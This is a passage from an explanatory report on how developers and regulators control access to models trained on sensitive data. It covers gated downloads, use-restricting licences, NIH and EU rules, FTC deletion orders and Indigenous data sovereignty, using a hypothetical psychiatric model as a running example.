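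When all researchers work on one platform, closing it cuts off everyone at once. When UK Biobank closed its platform, it terminated analyses that were still running. Researchers, many of whom had done nothing wrong, reported missed conference submissions and threatened thesis deadlines. UK Biobank covered their storage charges.

Results are also harder to reproduce, because other scientists can read the published code but must apply for access before running it on the same data. GRAIMatter recommends that environments save the exact software used to produce each exported model, so that an auditor can rebuild the model. If the model becomes part of a medical device, the environment's operator may have to keep the data and software for years after the researchers' grant ends to meet legal requirements.

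## Gated downloads and licences that restrict use

Few developers have a secure research environment or the staff to check what leaves it. They can set conditions more cheaply by posting a file on a public website and requiring people to agree to terms before downloading it. Hugging Face lets anyone who uploads a model or dataset gate it this way.

### What happens at the gate

Suppose the hospitals upload the psychiatric model to Hugging Face and turn on gated access. A visitor must log in and agree to share her username and email address. The hospitals can add questions, perhaps about her employer and her plans for the model. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, approval is automatic by default, so she gets the file as soon as she gives her details, whether or not they are true. The hospitals can instead choose to decide on each request themselves. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*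 describes the same default for datasets.

Approval always goes to an individual rather than an organisation, so the hospitals would have no signature from an official who can bind the visitor's employer. NIH requires such a signature for its genetic data.

Hugging Face keeps a list of the people with access. The hospitals can download the list and remove anyone at any time, and anyone they reject cannot apply again, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. But removal only blocks future downloads, and the person can still use a copy they already have.

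Manual approval can be quick, but it can also be inconsistent. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* explains that to access Llama 2, a language model from Meta, users read the licence, enter their details and tick a box. They should then get an email granting access within one working day. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had got permission on Meta's own website but not on Hugging Face. A reply explained that Meta's employees review requests by hand, and added that other models were available.

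### Apertus 1.5 and Safe-Psych

Two releases from 2026 use the same kind of gate for very different material. Apertus 1.5 is a pair of general-purpose models from Swiss public institutions, trained only on openly available data. Its gate records that users accept an acceptable-use policy and lets the developers send them updates (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). Entrants in Hack Apertus, a series of programming contests, are told to log in and accept the conditions.

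Safe-Psych is a set of 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Sibiu, Romania. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether language models can identify when there is too little information to make a diagnosis.

| | Apertus 1.5 | Safe-Psych |
|---|---|---|
| What people download | The weights of two general-purpose models | De-identified psychiatric notes in English |
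| What they must provide | A login and agreement to the use policy | A login, agreement to the terms, an affiliation and an intended use |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use | A Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use |
| Passing on copies | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Other limits | Those in the use policy | No attempts at re-identification and no clinical use |

Questions about affiliation and purpose protect patients only if somebody reads the answers and sometimes refuses access. Presacan and colleagues do not say whether anyone does. The number of questions is also a poor guide to how strict a gate is. SNAI, the partnership of two Swiss universities that publishes Apertus, wrote the form for the previous version, Apertus 1.0. That form collected each user's name, country, affiliation and IP address location, although the model was not built from patients' records.

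Safe-Psych protects patients mainly by editing the notes before release. The hospital removed names, addresses and identity numbers. The researchers then went through the notes by hand and deleted patients' own words, references to relatives, and distinctive features such as scars and tattoos. They replaced ages with ten-year bands, left out rare and violent cases, and released only an English translation. If somebody posts an ungated copy, even a patient's acquaintance may struggle to recognise her.

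This editing also removed details that psychiatrists use, which is one reason the researchers had new diagnoses made from the edited notes instead of keeping the hospital's. Such editing is practical for about a thousand short notes but not for the full histories of 100,000 patients, so the hospitals in the invented example would rely on the gate much more than Safe-Psych does.

### How common gates are

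*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. People checked 2,875 of the most downloaded models by hand to find out which were gated.

Gated models accounted for almost no downloads up to 2022. Models whose users only had to accept conditions made up 1.0% of downloads in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Models whose users also had to provide information made up another 1.2% in 2025, a larger share than before. This brought the total for gated models to 3.6% in 2025, and access requirements were becoming somewhat more demanding.

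These figures are shares of downloads. The share of models with a gate could be higher, because gates presumably deter some people from downloading. The figures are also a poor guide to medical models, which few people download compared with a popular image generator.

A gate on the original model may also not cover the version that people use, because whoever uploads a converted copy decides whether to gate it. Longpre and colleagues found that over 22% of recent downloads came from three organisations that mainly convert other developers' models to run more efficiently.

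### The LLaMA leak

Meta used a much stricter gate for LLaMA, the language model it announced in February 2023. Meta considered each researcher's application for the weights, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted them, but it could not remove the copies that people had already saved or were passing directly to one another.

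In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta kept a gate but changed its purpose from selecting a small group of researchers to making many people accept terms. The leak had shown how little selecting recipients could guarantee, although Meta also had commercial reasons to want developers to build on its models.

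Unlike the hospitals, Meta could respond to a leak by releasing its next model more widely, because its models were not built on confidential records.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

A gate affects who gets a model, while a use-restricting licence sets what those people may do with it. The best-known type is the Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, first proposed in 2018. It lets people copy, alter and share a model but forbids a list of uses.

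*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences that restrict use. Almost all the licences prohibited discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most had a clause about privacy. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, also forbids using the model to predict whether someone will commit fraud or another crime.

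The hospitals could use a licence to forbid using the psychiatric model to price insurance or screen job applicants, which de-identification and differential privacy do not prevent. But they would need to write their own list of forbidden uses. The licence for Stable Diffusion, for example, forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, so copying it unchanged could rule out the clinical work the psychiatric model is for.

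Many research teams lack the expertise to write a licence. One developer told McDuff and colleagues that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have needed resources the team did not have. Some of the same researchers therefore built an online licence generator that combines ten standard prohibitions with up to 15 optional ones. People used it to produce 308 licences in its first 14 months.

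RAILs also require anyone who shares the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. Suppose a university fine-tunes the psychiatric model and gives its version to a start-up, which sells it to an insurer. If the university and the start-up both pass on the ban on insurance pricing, the insurer receives the model with that ban attached, but if the university leaves it out, the start-up may never learn of it.

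*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that RAILs accounted for 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences for 61.5%. These percentages only make sense as shares of the roughly 650,000 models that had a licence. If so, about 79,000 models had a RAIL, or fewer than 5% of all the models surveyed.

The 2024 study counted 41,700 models with RAILs, 24.0% of licensed models at the time. The number of models with these licences has therefore nearly doubled while their share has halved, although the two studies may not have defined the category identically. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models whose licences include a use policy also fell, from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2024, and stayed there in 2025.

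Some developers have switched between restrictive and open licences. Stable Diffusion was first released with use restrictions, then under an open-source licence, and later with restrictions again. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such limits. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers are unsure about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

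### Who could enforce a licence

A licence can rest on contract or on copyright, and the difference matters most after a leak. A contract binds only the person who accepted it. If a researcher clicks "agree" and then gives the psychiatric model to an insurer, the hospitals can sue her for breach of contract, but not the insurer, which never agreed to the terms. If the hospitals hold copyright in the weights, they can also act against the insurer for copying them without permission, because copyright applies even to people who never accepted the licence.

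It is uncertain whether developers hold copyright in a model's weights, because copyright generally protects what people create, and an automated training process sets the weights. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that many restrictions in AI developers' terms of use would be hard to enforce.

The right to sue normally belongs to whoever issued the licence. Neither the patients nor a caller whose voice the insurer analyses is a party to it, so they would depend on the hospitals to discover the misuse and act. McDuff and colleagues explain that software can scan public code for licensed material but is much less able to detect how people use it. An insurer that runs the model on its own computers leaves nothing public to scan. A hospital group with one model to offer also has far less to withhold from a rule-breaker than NIH does.

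Courts have enforced ordinary open-source licences, as Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) note in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. In Jacobsen v. Katzer, an American court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright law. In 2024 a French appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for violating a software licence.

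These rulings are encouraging for licensors, but they only partly apply to a RAIL. Both cases involved code that people had written, so copyright clearly covered it. Both also concerned how a company had distributed the code, which outsiders can inspect, rather than a forbidden use inside a company. According to McDuff and his co-authors, courts had not yet tested a clause forbidding particular uses as of 2025.

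### What the licence audits count

Evidence on compliance comes mainly from comparing licences. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of 1.6 million models, then looked for the more popular ones in software projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They confirmed that 136,375 projects used about 7,000 of the models, and compared each model's licence with those of the projects that used it.

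The model's licence conflicted with the project's in 128,568 of 362,424 comparisons (35.5%). In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had an AI licence with conditions such as use restrictions, and the project had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use. Projects kept the model's type of licence in only 0.4% of the cases that involved AI licences.

The 35.5% depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. They found conflicts in only 3.2% of cases when they applied the compatibility rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, but those rules were not designed for AI licences. The researchers' own rules are better suited to RAILs because they include the duty to pass restrictions on.

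But that duty generally falls on people who distribute the model, and many of these projects might not do so. A program can simply name a model in one line of code, and each user's computer then downloads the weights from Hugging Face under the original licence. The permissive licence then covers only the program's code. The audit probably counts some of these projects as conflicts, so 35.5% is not a reliable estimate of how many developers broke a licence. Jewitt and colleagues point out that the audit could also miss conflicts, since a more cautious lawyer would object to some combinations that their rules accept.

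The audit also did not examine what anyone used the models for. If a developer built a spelling checker on a model with a RAIL and released it under the MIT licence, the audit would count a conflict because she had dropped the restrictions, even though nobody had been harmed. It would find nothing wrong at an insurer that kept the hospitals' licence intact in its files but used the psychiatric model to set premiums.

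Dropping a licence restriction can make harm more likely, because the next user may not know the restriction existed. Carelessness seems to explain most cases better than bad intentions do, since the developers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their project.

The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues checked whether models labelled with a permissive licence include the licence text. The MIT, Apache and BSD licences allow almost any use, but people who redistribute the work must keep the licence text and any copyright notice. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, 95.8% lacked the full text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of its uses in software projects preserved the notice.

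The researchers call this "permissive-washing", because the label implies a freedom that is legally uncertain without the missing documents. None of these licences restricts use, so the audit does not measure how often people ignore a ban on, for example, disinformation. It does suggest that developers treat licences on Hugging Face largely as labels. On GitHub, where a separate licence file is customary, 74.2% of the projects had both documents. That gap suggests that website design affects compliance, and that Hugging Face could improve it by requiring a licence file.

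A missing licence text would matter more for a RAIL than for an MIT licence, because most developers know roughly what "MIT" allows but can't tell from the name "RAIL" that the hospitals forbid using the model for insurance pricing.

### What a weak gate can still do

Defenders of light gates can concede that a determined person will get past them and still argue that a gate creates a record of who has the model, gives the developer a legal basis for having copies removed, and shows users the rules when they download it.

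The record is most useful for reaching honest users. If the hospitals found that the psychiatric model was repeating a patient's notes, they could email everyone on the list and ask them to install a corrected version. SNAI has a similar plan for Apertus 1.0. When people ask it to delete their personal data, it intends to publish a file that users can apply to filter those details out of the model's answers, and it advises users to download a new file every six months. The model's page, *Apertus 70B 2509*, states that no filter is available yet.

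Such a list also becomes incomplete as soon as somebody shares a copy of the model. A page titled *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated* offers the smaller Apertus 1.0 model without the gate. The page reproduces the use policy, but the developers get no record of who downloads the model there.

The record is even less useful for tracing a leak, because users can give false names and everyone receives the same file. If 2,000 people have downloaded the psychiatric model and a copy appears online, the hospitals cannot tell from the copy which user posted it. Researchers are working on ways to mark models so that their owners can recognise them. To identify the leaker, the hospitals would have to give each user a differently marked copy, and the mark would have to survive further training.

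The legal basis depends on what the terms say about sharing. Safe-Psych's terms forbid it, so a user who posts the notes has broken her agreement, while Apertus's licence allows it. A commenter in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argues that people who receive a copy from another user need to follow only the Apache licence and don't have to accept the use policy. If that is right, the developers can hold the original downloader to the policy but not the people she gives the model to. The hospitals should therefore put their restrictions in the licence and not only on the download page.

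Even with a good legal basis, enforcement has limited effect. Meta's takedown requests led some websites to remove LLaMA, which made it slightly harder to find. The requests did not establish that Meta owned copyright in the weights, because a website can comply without a court deciding the question.

Telling users the rules takes almost no effort, and it may influence people who want to follow them but would not have thought about them. A student might not realise that she should keep the psychiatric model off a shared computer until she reads it on the download page. A clear ban may also deter a large insurer, even if the hospitals would probably never find out about a violation, because the insurer's lawyers are likely to read the licence before it builds a product on the model. The ban will do much less to deter someone who wants to extract patients' records and has no reputation to lose.

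## Legal rules that treat a trained model as protected data

A licence on the psychiatric model may not bind an insurer that never accepted it. A legal rule can bind that insurer, but only if the rule covers the model. Laws and contracts already protect the patients' notes. They also protect the weights if the weights count as another form of the notes, rather than as a new product that the hospitals can share as they like.

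Regulators have taken two approaches to whether a trained model counts as protected data. US agencies have mostly looked at a model's origin, restricting models trained on protected or improperly obtained records even if little of that data remains in the model. European data protection regulators treat a model as personal data only if someone could use it to extract information about people in its training data.

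### NIH's ban on sharing generative models

Approved users of NIH's restricted genetic data may not pass on the data or anything derived from it, and they must destroy all of it when the project closes. In March 2025, NIH announced in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* that these derivatives include generative models trained on the data, along with their parameters.

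A university can train a generative model on the data if NIH approves that use, but it can share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users. It must delete the model when the project ends, unless it renews the project. Pasting the data into a public chatbot also breaks the agreement.

NIH's wording was not entirely clear. One sentence of the notice describes training such a model as a violation in itself, but NIH later allows training with approval. According to *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Lowe, 2025), Washington University in St. Louis told its researchers that they needed NIH's approval to train generative models.

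NIH imposed the ban because a model may memorise its training data and leak it to people no committee has approved. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025) describes the ban as a temporary pause. NIH asked for comments by July 16 on how serious the risk of leaks was, which privacy techniques could reduce it, and what other safeguards might work.

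It is unclear when a pause of this kind would end. In March, NIH had presented the rule as an interpretation of an agreement that users had already signed, so the restriction lasts until NIH changes the agreement or its interpretation. NIH promised guidance on sharing models and has since released the comments it received, listed among its *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*, but it does not appear to have issued the guidance. In the meantime, the National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data* tells researchers to follow the existing rule.

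NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) covers people who build software and infrastructure with restricted data. They still may not share derivatives without approval and must destroy them when they finish, and these terms now also apply to repositories outside NIH's genomic data policy. The update's examples of derivatives are imputed datasets, in which software has filled in missing values, and single-letter variations in DNA. It does not mention models, so it is unclear whether NIH would treat a model trained on brain scans from one of these repositories as a derivative.

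The March notice is also limited to generative models, even though Knolle and colleagues showed that a model that only classifies medical images can expose individual patients too.

### The European test for anonymity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because personal information may remain "absorbed" in its parameters even though no parameter looks like a record. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, issued the opinion at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator.

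Some models can never be anonymous because revealing people is their purpose. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice and a model designed to answer questions about people in its training data. Regulators have to assess other models case by case. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of either of these events:

- someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
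- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

The regulator has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". An attack that reliably exposed 0.01% of the hospitals' 100,000 patients would expose ten people, and regulators might disagree about whether that is acceptable.

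The EDPB mentions membership inference as a risk, so the psychiatric model could fail the test even if it never repeats a sentence from a patient's notes.

The developer has to supply the evidence. The hospitals would need to document how they limited the personal data they used, how they made patients harder to identify, what they did to prevent extraction, and how well the model withstood current attacks. The law firm BCLP's *EDPB opinion on AI models* adds data protection impact assessments to the list. If the regulator finds these documents unconvincing, the hospitals may have broken their duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record.

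*Unboxing the EDPB Opinion on AI Models* (2024), from the law firm Gibson Dunn, calls the test a high bar. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* questions whether the recommended measures are feasible for developers.

Whether the model counts as anonymous also depends on how the hospitals release it. BCLP notes that regulators assess public and private models differently. A model might qualify as anonymous behind a query service with strict limits but not as a public download, because anyone with the weights can try more attacks. Gating can therefore change a model's legal status as well as its risk. But if the weights leak, the hospitals can no longer rely on an assessment that assumed nobody outside had them.

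Releasing a model that fails the test can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to the weights, so everyone who holds them needs a legal basis. Health data also needs an exception to the general ban on processing sensitive data, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. The EDPB left sensitive data out of its analysis but drew attention to a strict ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Under that ruling, if an organisation collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. A regulator might apply similar reasoning to a model that has memorised a single diagnosis.

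### What may leave a European secure environment

The law that creates the European Health Data Space is stricter about models that count as personal data, because researchers will not be allowed to download them. It came into force in March 2025, and its rules on reusing health data for purposes such as research start to apply in March 2029, or in 2031 for some types of data, including genomes. Researchers will apply to a national health data access body and work in a secure environment. They may train algorithms on the data there but may download only non-personal data, and the access body must check each download.

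The download rule doesn't mention weights, so access bodies will presumably need something like the EDPB's test to decide whether a model is non-personal. Under the GDPR alone, the hospitals could give a model that contains personal data to a partner clinic if both had a legal basis. But if a researcher had trained the same model in a secure environment under the new law, she could not take it out, even for that clinic.

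The law also forbids people who get data this way from using it to raise insurance premiums or make hiring decisions. It is less clear whether this ban would apply to a model that an access body had released as non-personal. If it does not, an insurer could use a psychiatric model to raise premiums because the model had passed a privacy test.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, one change would make the definition of personal data depend on whether a particular organisation could identify someone with the means it is likely to use. The psychiatric model's weights might then still be personal data for the hospitals, but not for a small clinic that received them and had no realistic way to identify the patients.

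The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that this would narrow the definition further than recent court rulings had and encourage organisations to look for loopholes. The objection is strong for a model that people can copy, because a clinic that cannot attack the model could pass it to someone who can.

Member states' governments have also resisted the change. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations in February. The text dropped the new GDPR definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

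The Commission also wants to let developers process "residual" sensitive data under strict conditions (Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and GDPR*). This would help a developer whose large training set happens to contain some medical details, but probably not the hospitals, whose training data is medical by design. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act part of the package in May 2026, but had not agreed on the data law part by mid-June (Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026)).

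### When the training itself was unlawful

The EDPB considers what it would mean for later users of the model if the hospitals had no legal basis for training it on patients' notes.

| What happens after the unlawful training | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the hospitals keep using it | The regulator decides case by case whether the use is unlawful too |
| The model retains personal data and a clinic starts using it | The regulator considers whether the clinic properly checked how the hospitals had trained it |
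| The hospitals make the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its use |

A clinic's check should cover the source of the data and any finding by a court or regulator that the training broke the law. The riskier the clinic's planned use, the more thorough the check should be. A clinic that downloads a psychiatric model from a public website without reading about its origin would have a weak defence.

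The last row creates a questionable incentive, because a developer can train a model unlawfully, anonymise it and keep most of the benefit. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that regulators can still punish the original breach with fines, temporary limits on processing or orders to erase the unlawfully processed data. The EDPB also accepts that a regulator may sometimes order a developer to erase the model itself.

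The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered this several times. Its best-known case concerns Everalbum, a Californian company whose app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos. In 2017 the company added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. It later told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, this was true only for users in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the EU. For everyone else the feature was on by default, and until April 2019 they could not turn it off.

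Everalbum took millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public images to train its own face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. It promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them for years. The FTC charged the company with deceiving its users, and the two sides announced a settlement in January 2021.

Everalbum paid no fine, but the FTC required it to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, along with the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without users' express consent. It also had to delete every model and algorithm developed even partly with users' photos. The FTC did not have to show that anyone could recover a face from those models. It wanted to stop the company from profiting from data obtained by deception, and deleting only the photos would have left Everalbum with the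 most valuable result.

The FTC had issued a similar order in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. Later orders covered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, for collecting children's data without their parents' permission, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using face recognition in shops.

These orders are a strong deterrent to a company whose main asset is a model, but they have limits. The Everalbum order came from a settlement, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed the deletion on a company that fought it. An order also binds only the company, not others who have copied the weights. And the FTC's general consumer protection powers do not cover most non-profit organisations, including many American hospitals.

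### The psychiatric model under both tests

NIH's notice does not apply to the psychiatric model as described so far, because the hospitals trained it on their own notes. Suppose instead they had put the notes into an NIH repository with the patients' genomes, and a university with NIH's approval had trained the model on both. For the European test, suppose the hospitals are in the EU and trained the model lawfully.

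| | NIH's rule | The European test |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Did an approved user train a generative model on restricted data? | Could someone obtain patients' data from the model? |
| A model with no detectable leaks | Only approved collaborators may have it | It may be anonymous, and then the GDPR does not restrict sharing it |
| A model that repeats patients' notes | Only approved collaborators may have it | It is personal data, and each recipient needs a legal basis |
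| The end of the project | The university must delete the model | An anonymous model can stay in use |

The two approaches differ most for a model with no detectable leakage of its training data. NIH would still keep the model from the public, whereas European hospitals could post it on Hugging Face if their regulator accepted the evidence that it doesn't leak. The outcomes are closer for a model that repeats notes from its training data, since both systems allow limited sharing but make public release very difficult.

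NIH's rule also depends on who trained the model. If the hospitals trained an identical model on their own copies of the notes and genomes, it would carry the same risk, but the notice would not bind them because they had not obtained the data from NIH. NIH's draft data policy would not cover the hospitals' model either, because its requirements do not mention generative models.

An origin-based ban has the advantage of keeping the model away from the insurer, though NIH did not give this as a reason for the ban. European hospitals could give a perfectly anonymous model to anyone, including the insurer.

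### Should the rule depend on how much a model leaks?

Nemecek and colleagues found that genomic models differ widely in how much they leak. NIH's blanket ban nevertheless places the same restriction on a model that memorises whole sequences as on one that memorises almost nothing. The ban may also discourage developers from protecting their models, because protection would reduce accuracy and they still could not share the result.

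Medical organisations have made a similar complaint about NIH's wider draft policy. AMIA (2026), an association for health informatics, wants a flexible framework based on risk instead of fixed categories of data. It also asks NIH to support AI development that others can reproduce inside controlled environments. The AAMC, which represents American medical colleges, objects that the draft is not based on risk.

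The best defence of the ban is that there is no accepted test for telling safe models from unsafe ones. A model that resists today's attacks may fail against next year's, and nobody can recall released weights if the test was wrong. Differential privacy would avoid part of this problem, but regulators have not agreed on a value of ε. The EDPB's approach does not solve it either, because each regulator judges the evidence for itself and two could reach different conclusions about the same model.

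This is a good reason to keep the weights off public websites for now, but a weaker reason to destroy them at the end of a project, since other scientists then cannot check the published results without retraining the model. NIH could instead keep finished models in its own repositories and make researchers apply for them as they do for the original data, as UK Biobank already does with Delphi-2M. Nobody would need to measure how much a model leaks before depositing it, because everyone who received it would also be approved to see the records it might reveal.

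## Communities that govern their own data and models

Under NIH's rule and the European test for anonymity, officials and developers decide what happens to a model. Some communities, most of them Indigenous peoples, want to make that decision themselves. Outsiders have often collected Indigenous peoples' data for one purpose and used it for another. These communities argue that some data belongs to a people as a whole, so researchers need the group's consent as well as each person's.

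### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, have one of the highest rates of diabetes in the world, with 45% of men and 50% of women affected. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) describes what followed, drawing on an investigation that the tribe and the university jointly commissioned.

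Martin recruited a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the tribe would not be interested, and he repeatedly assured the Tribal Council that the project was only about diabetes. The team began collecting blood in 1990. More than 100 people signed a form that gave a much broader purpose, "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". From 1991 to 1994, another researcher asked only for spoken consent and mentioned only diabetes.

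The team took blood from over 200 people. Researchers used it in 23 papers, articles and dissertations, 15 of which dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. Markow also sent samples to other universities, some with identifying details. The tribe found out in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai undergraduate, attended a doctoral student's presentation and asked whether he had the tribe's permission. The Tribal Council banished the university's staff from the reservation.

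Markow said the consent form allowed her to study any disease or behavioural problem. When Tilousi and others sued, a federal court dismissed their claim about consent because they had known they were giving blood. The court held that this consent would stand even if they had been deceived about the purpose. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe. According to *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010), the settlement did not resolve what counts as adequate consent for storing samples and using them in later, unrelated studies.

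An honest and specific consent form would have solved only part of the problem. A finding about inbreeding describes the whole tribe, including people who never gave blood, and the migration studies contradicted the tribe's religious beliefs. Markow wrote in a grant application that 7% of the Havasupai had schizophrenia, although a pharmacist who oversaw medical services there knew of no study that could have produced the figure. As with the ABCD data, removing individuals' names would not have prevented this harm. According to *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, it can arise whenever samples keep the group's name.

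Models raise the same problem. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 patients in the psychiatric example belong to one tribe, and the hospitals ask each of them for consent. If 500 refuse, the hospitals can leave out their notes, but the model may still learn from the other 1,500 that members of the tribe often have a certain diagnosis. An employer could then apply that to anyone in the tribe, including the 500. Requiring everyone's consent would protect them, but it would also let one person block a model that the other 1,999 want, so the tribe needs some way to decide together.

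### OCAP and CARE

Two sets of principles describe what such a decision should cover. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998 while planning a health survey. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published CARE (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 as a response to the open data movement. *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* criticises that movement for encouraging more sharing while ignoring differences in power.

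Both sets concern data in general, so the last column of this table applies them to the psychiatric model, assuming that some of the notes come from members of one Indigenous nation.

| Principle | Meaning | What the hospitals would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (OCAP) | A community owns its information collectively, as a person owns hers | Accept that training the model did not make it entirely theirs |
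| Control (OCAP) | The community may control every stage of research | Get approval before training as well as before release |
| Access (OCAP) | The community can obtain data about itself, wherever it is, and manage others' access | Let the nation use and test the model, and decide who else may |
| Possession (OCAP) | The community physically controls the data | Keep the weights on the nation's computers |
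| Collective benefit (CARE) | The community should gain from the data | Show that the release will help, for example by improving the nation's own clinic |
| Authority to control (CARE) | The community's governing bodies decide about its data | Accept a refusal |
| Responsibility (CARE) | Those who use the data answer to the people it describes | Report to a named body on how people use the model |
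| Ethics (CARE) | The community's own values determine what counts as harm, including future harm | Assess later uses with the nation and attach any limits to the model |

The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* defines the OCAP principles and describes possession as the mechanism by which a community can assert and protect its ownership. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's lawsuit against the Lakota Language Consortium shows why possession matters. *Avoiding the next digital divide* (Gray, Satterfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tribe says the organisation exploited its elders to record their language and now refuses to share the recordings.

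CARE has no equivalent of OCAP's possession principle, so the hospitals could keep the weights if the nation agreed. Posting the weights on a public website would be hard to reconcile with OCAP under any licence. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes CARE as a minimum standard and gives priority to a community's own rules where they exist. The hospitals would therefore have to find out which rules the nation uses before relying on CARE.

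Neither set of principles is a law. First Nations have given OCAP practical force by passing their own privacy laws, creating research review committees and signing data-sharing agreements. Where no such rule or contract applies, a developer can ignore both sets.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has gone furthest in building its own model. It is a charity that belongs to five iwi, or tribes (RNZ, *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools*, 2024). Its archive holds about 1,000 hours of spoken Māori from more than 30 years, and it trains models only on recordings whose contributors have consented (The Spinoff, *Reclaiming the future*). Te Hiku Media's speech recognition system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English (*Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values*, 2026).

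Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after the Māori word for guardianship, contributors keep ownership of their recordings, but Te Hiku decides how others may use the models. In the version for software developers, Te Hiku remains guardian of the speech service. In the version for people who record themselves in its app, Te Hiku becomes guardian of the recordings and may use them to improve its models. The terms require uses to benefit Māori and forbid discrimination and surveillance. Te Hiku calls the document a living licence and expects to change it.

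The wording of Te Hiku's licence is no easier to enforce than that of a standard use-restricting licence. Te Hiku is better protected by offering its tools through a query service, which lets it cut off developers who break the terms. The five iwi have influence through the organisation they own, but individual speakers have little say once they contribute.

Public money has paid for much of this work. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes an early transcription project that New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund supported, and the seven years of government funding that followed for Papa Reo, a platform meant to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools.

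A newer Māori text-to-speech project has less secure support. Keegan, who works on it, found a Wellington company, Catalyst IT, that donated web hosting and enough computing power to run the voice for a year. Because the host is local, the team can decide who uses the voice without a large foreign company's permission. When the year ends, the project will need another donation or a source of income.

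### A biobank, a cooperative and a trust

The Native BioData Consortium stores biological samples and data rather than offering a model. Kimmich's *Sovereign by Design* describes it as the first Indigenous-led non-profit biobank in the United States. Indigenous scientists and tribal members run it within tribal jurisdiction and keep its data physically isolated from outside networks. It bases decisions on communal consent, which Kimmich contrasts with the individual consent used in most American research.

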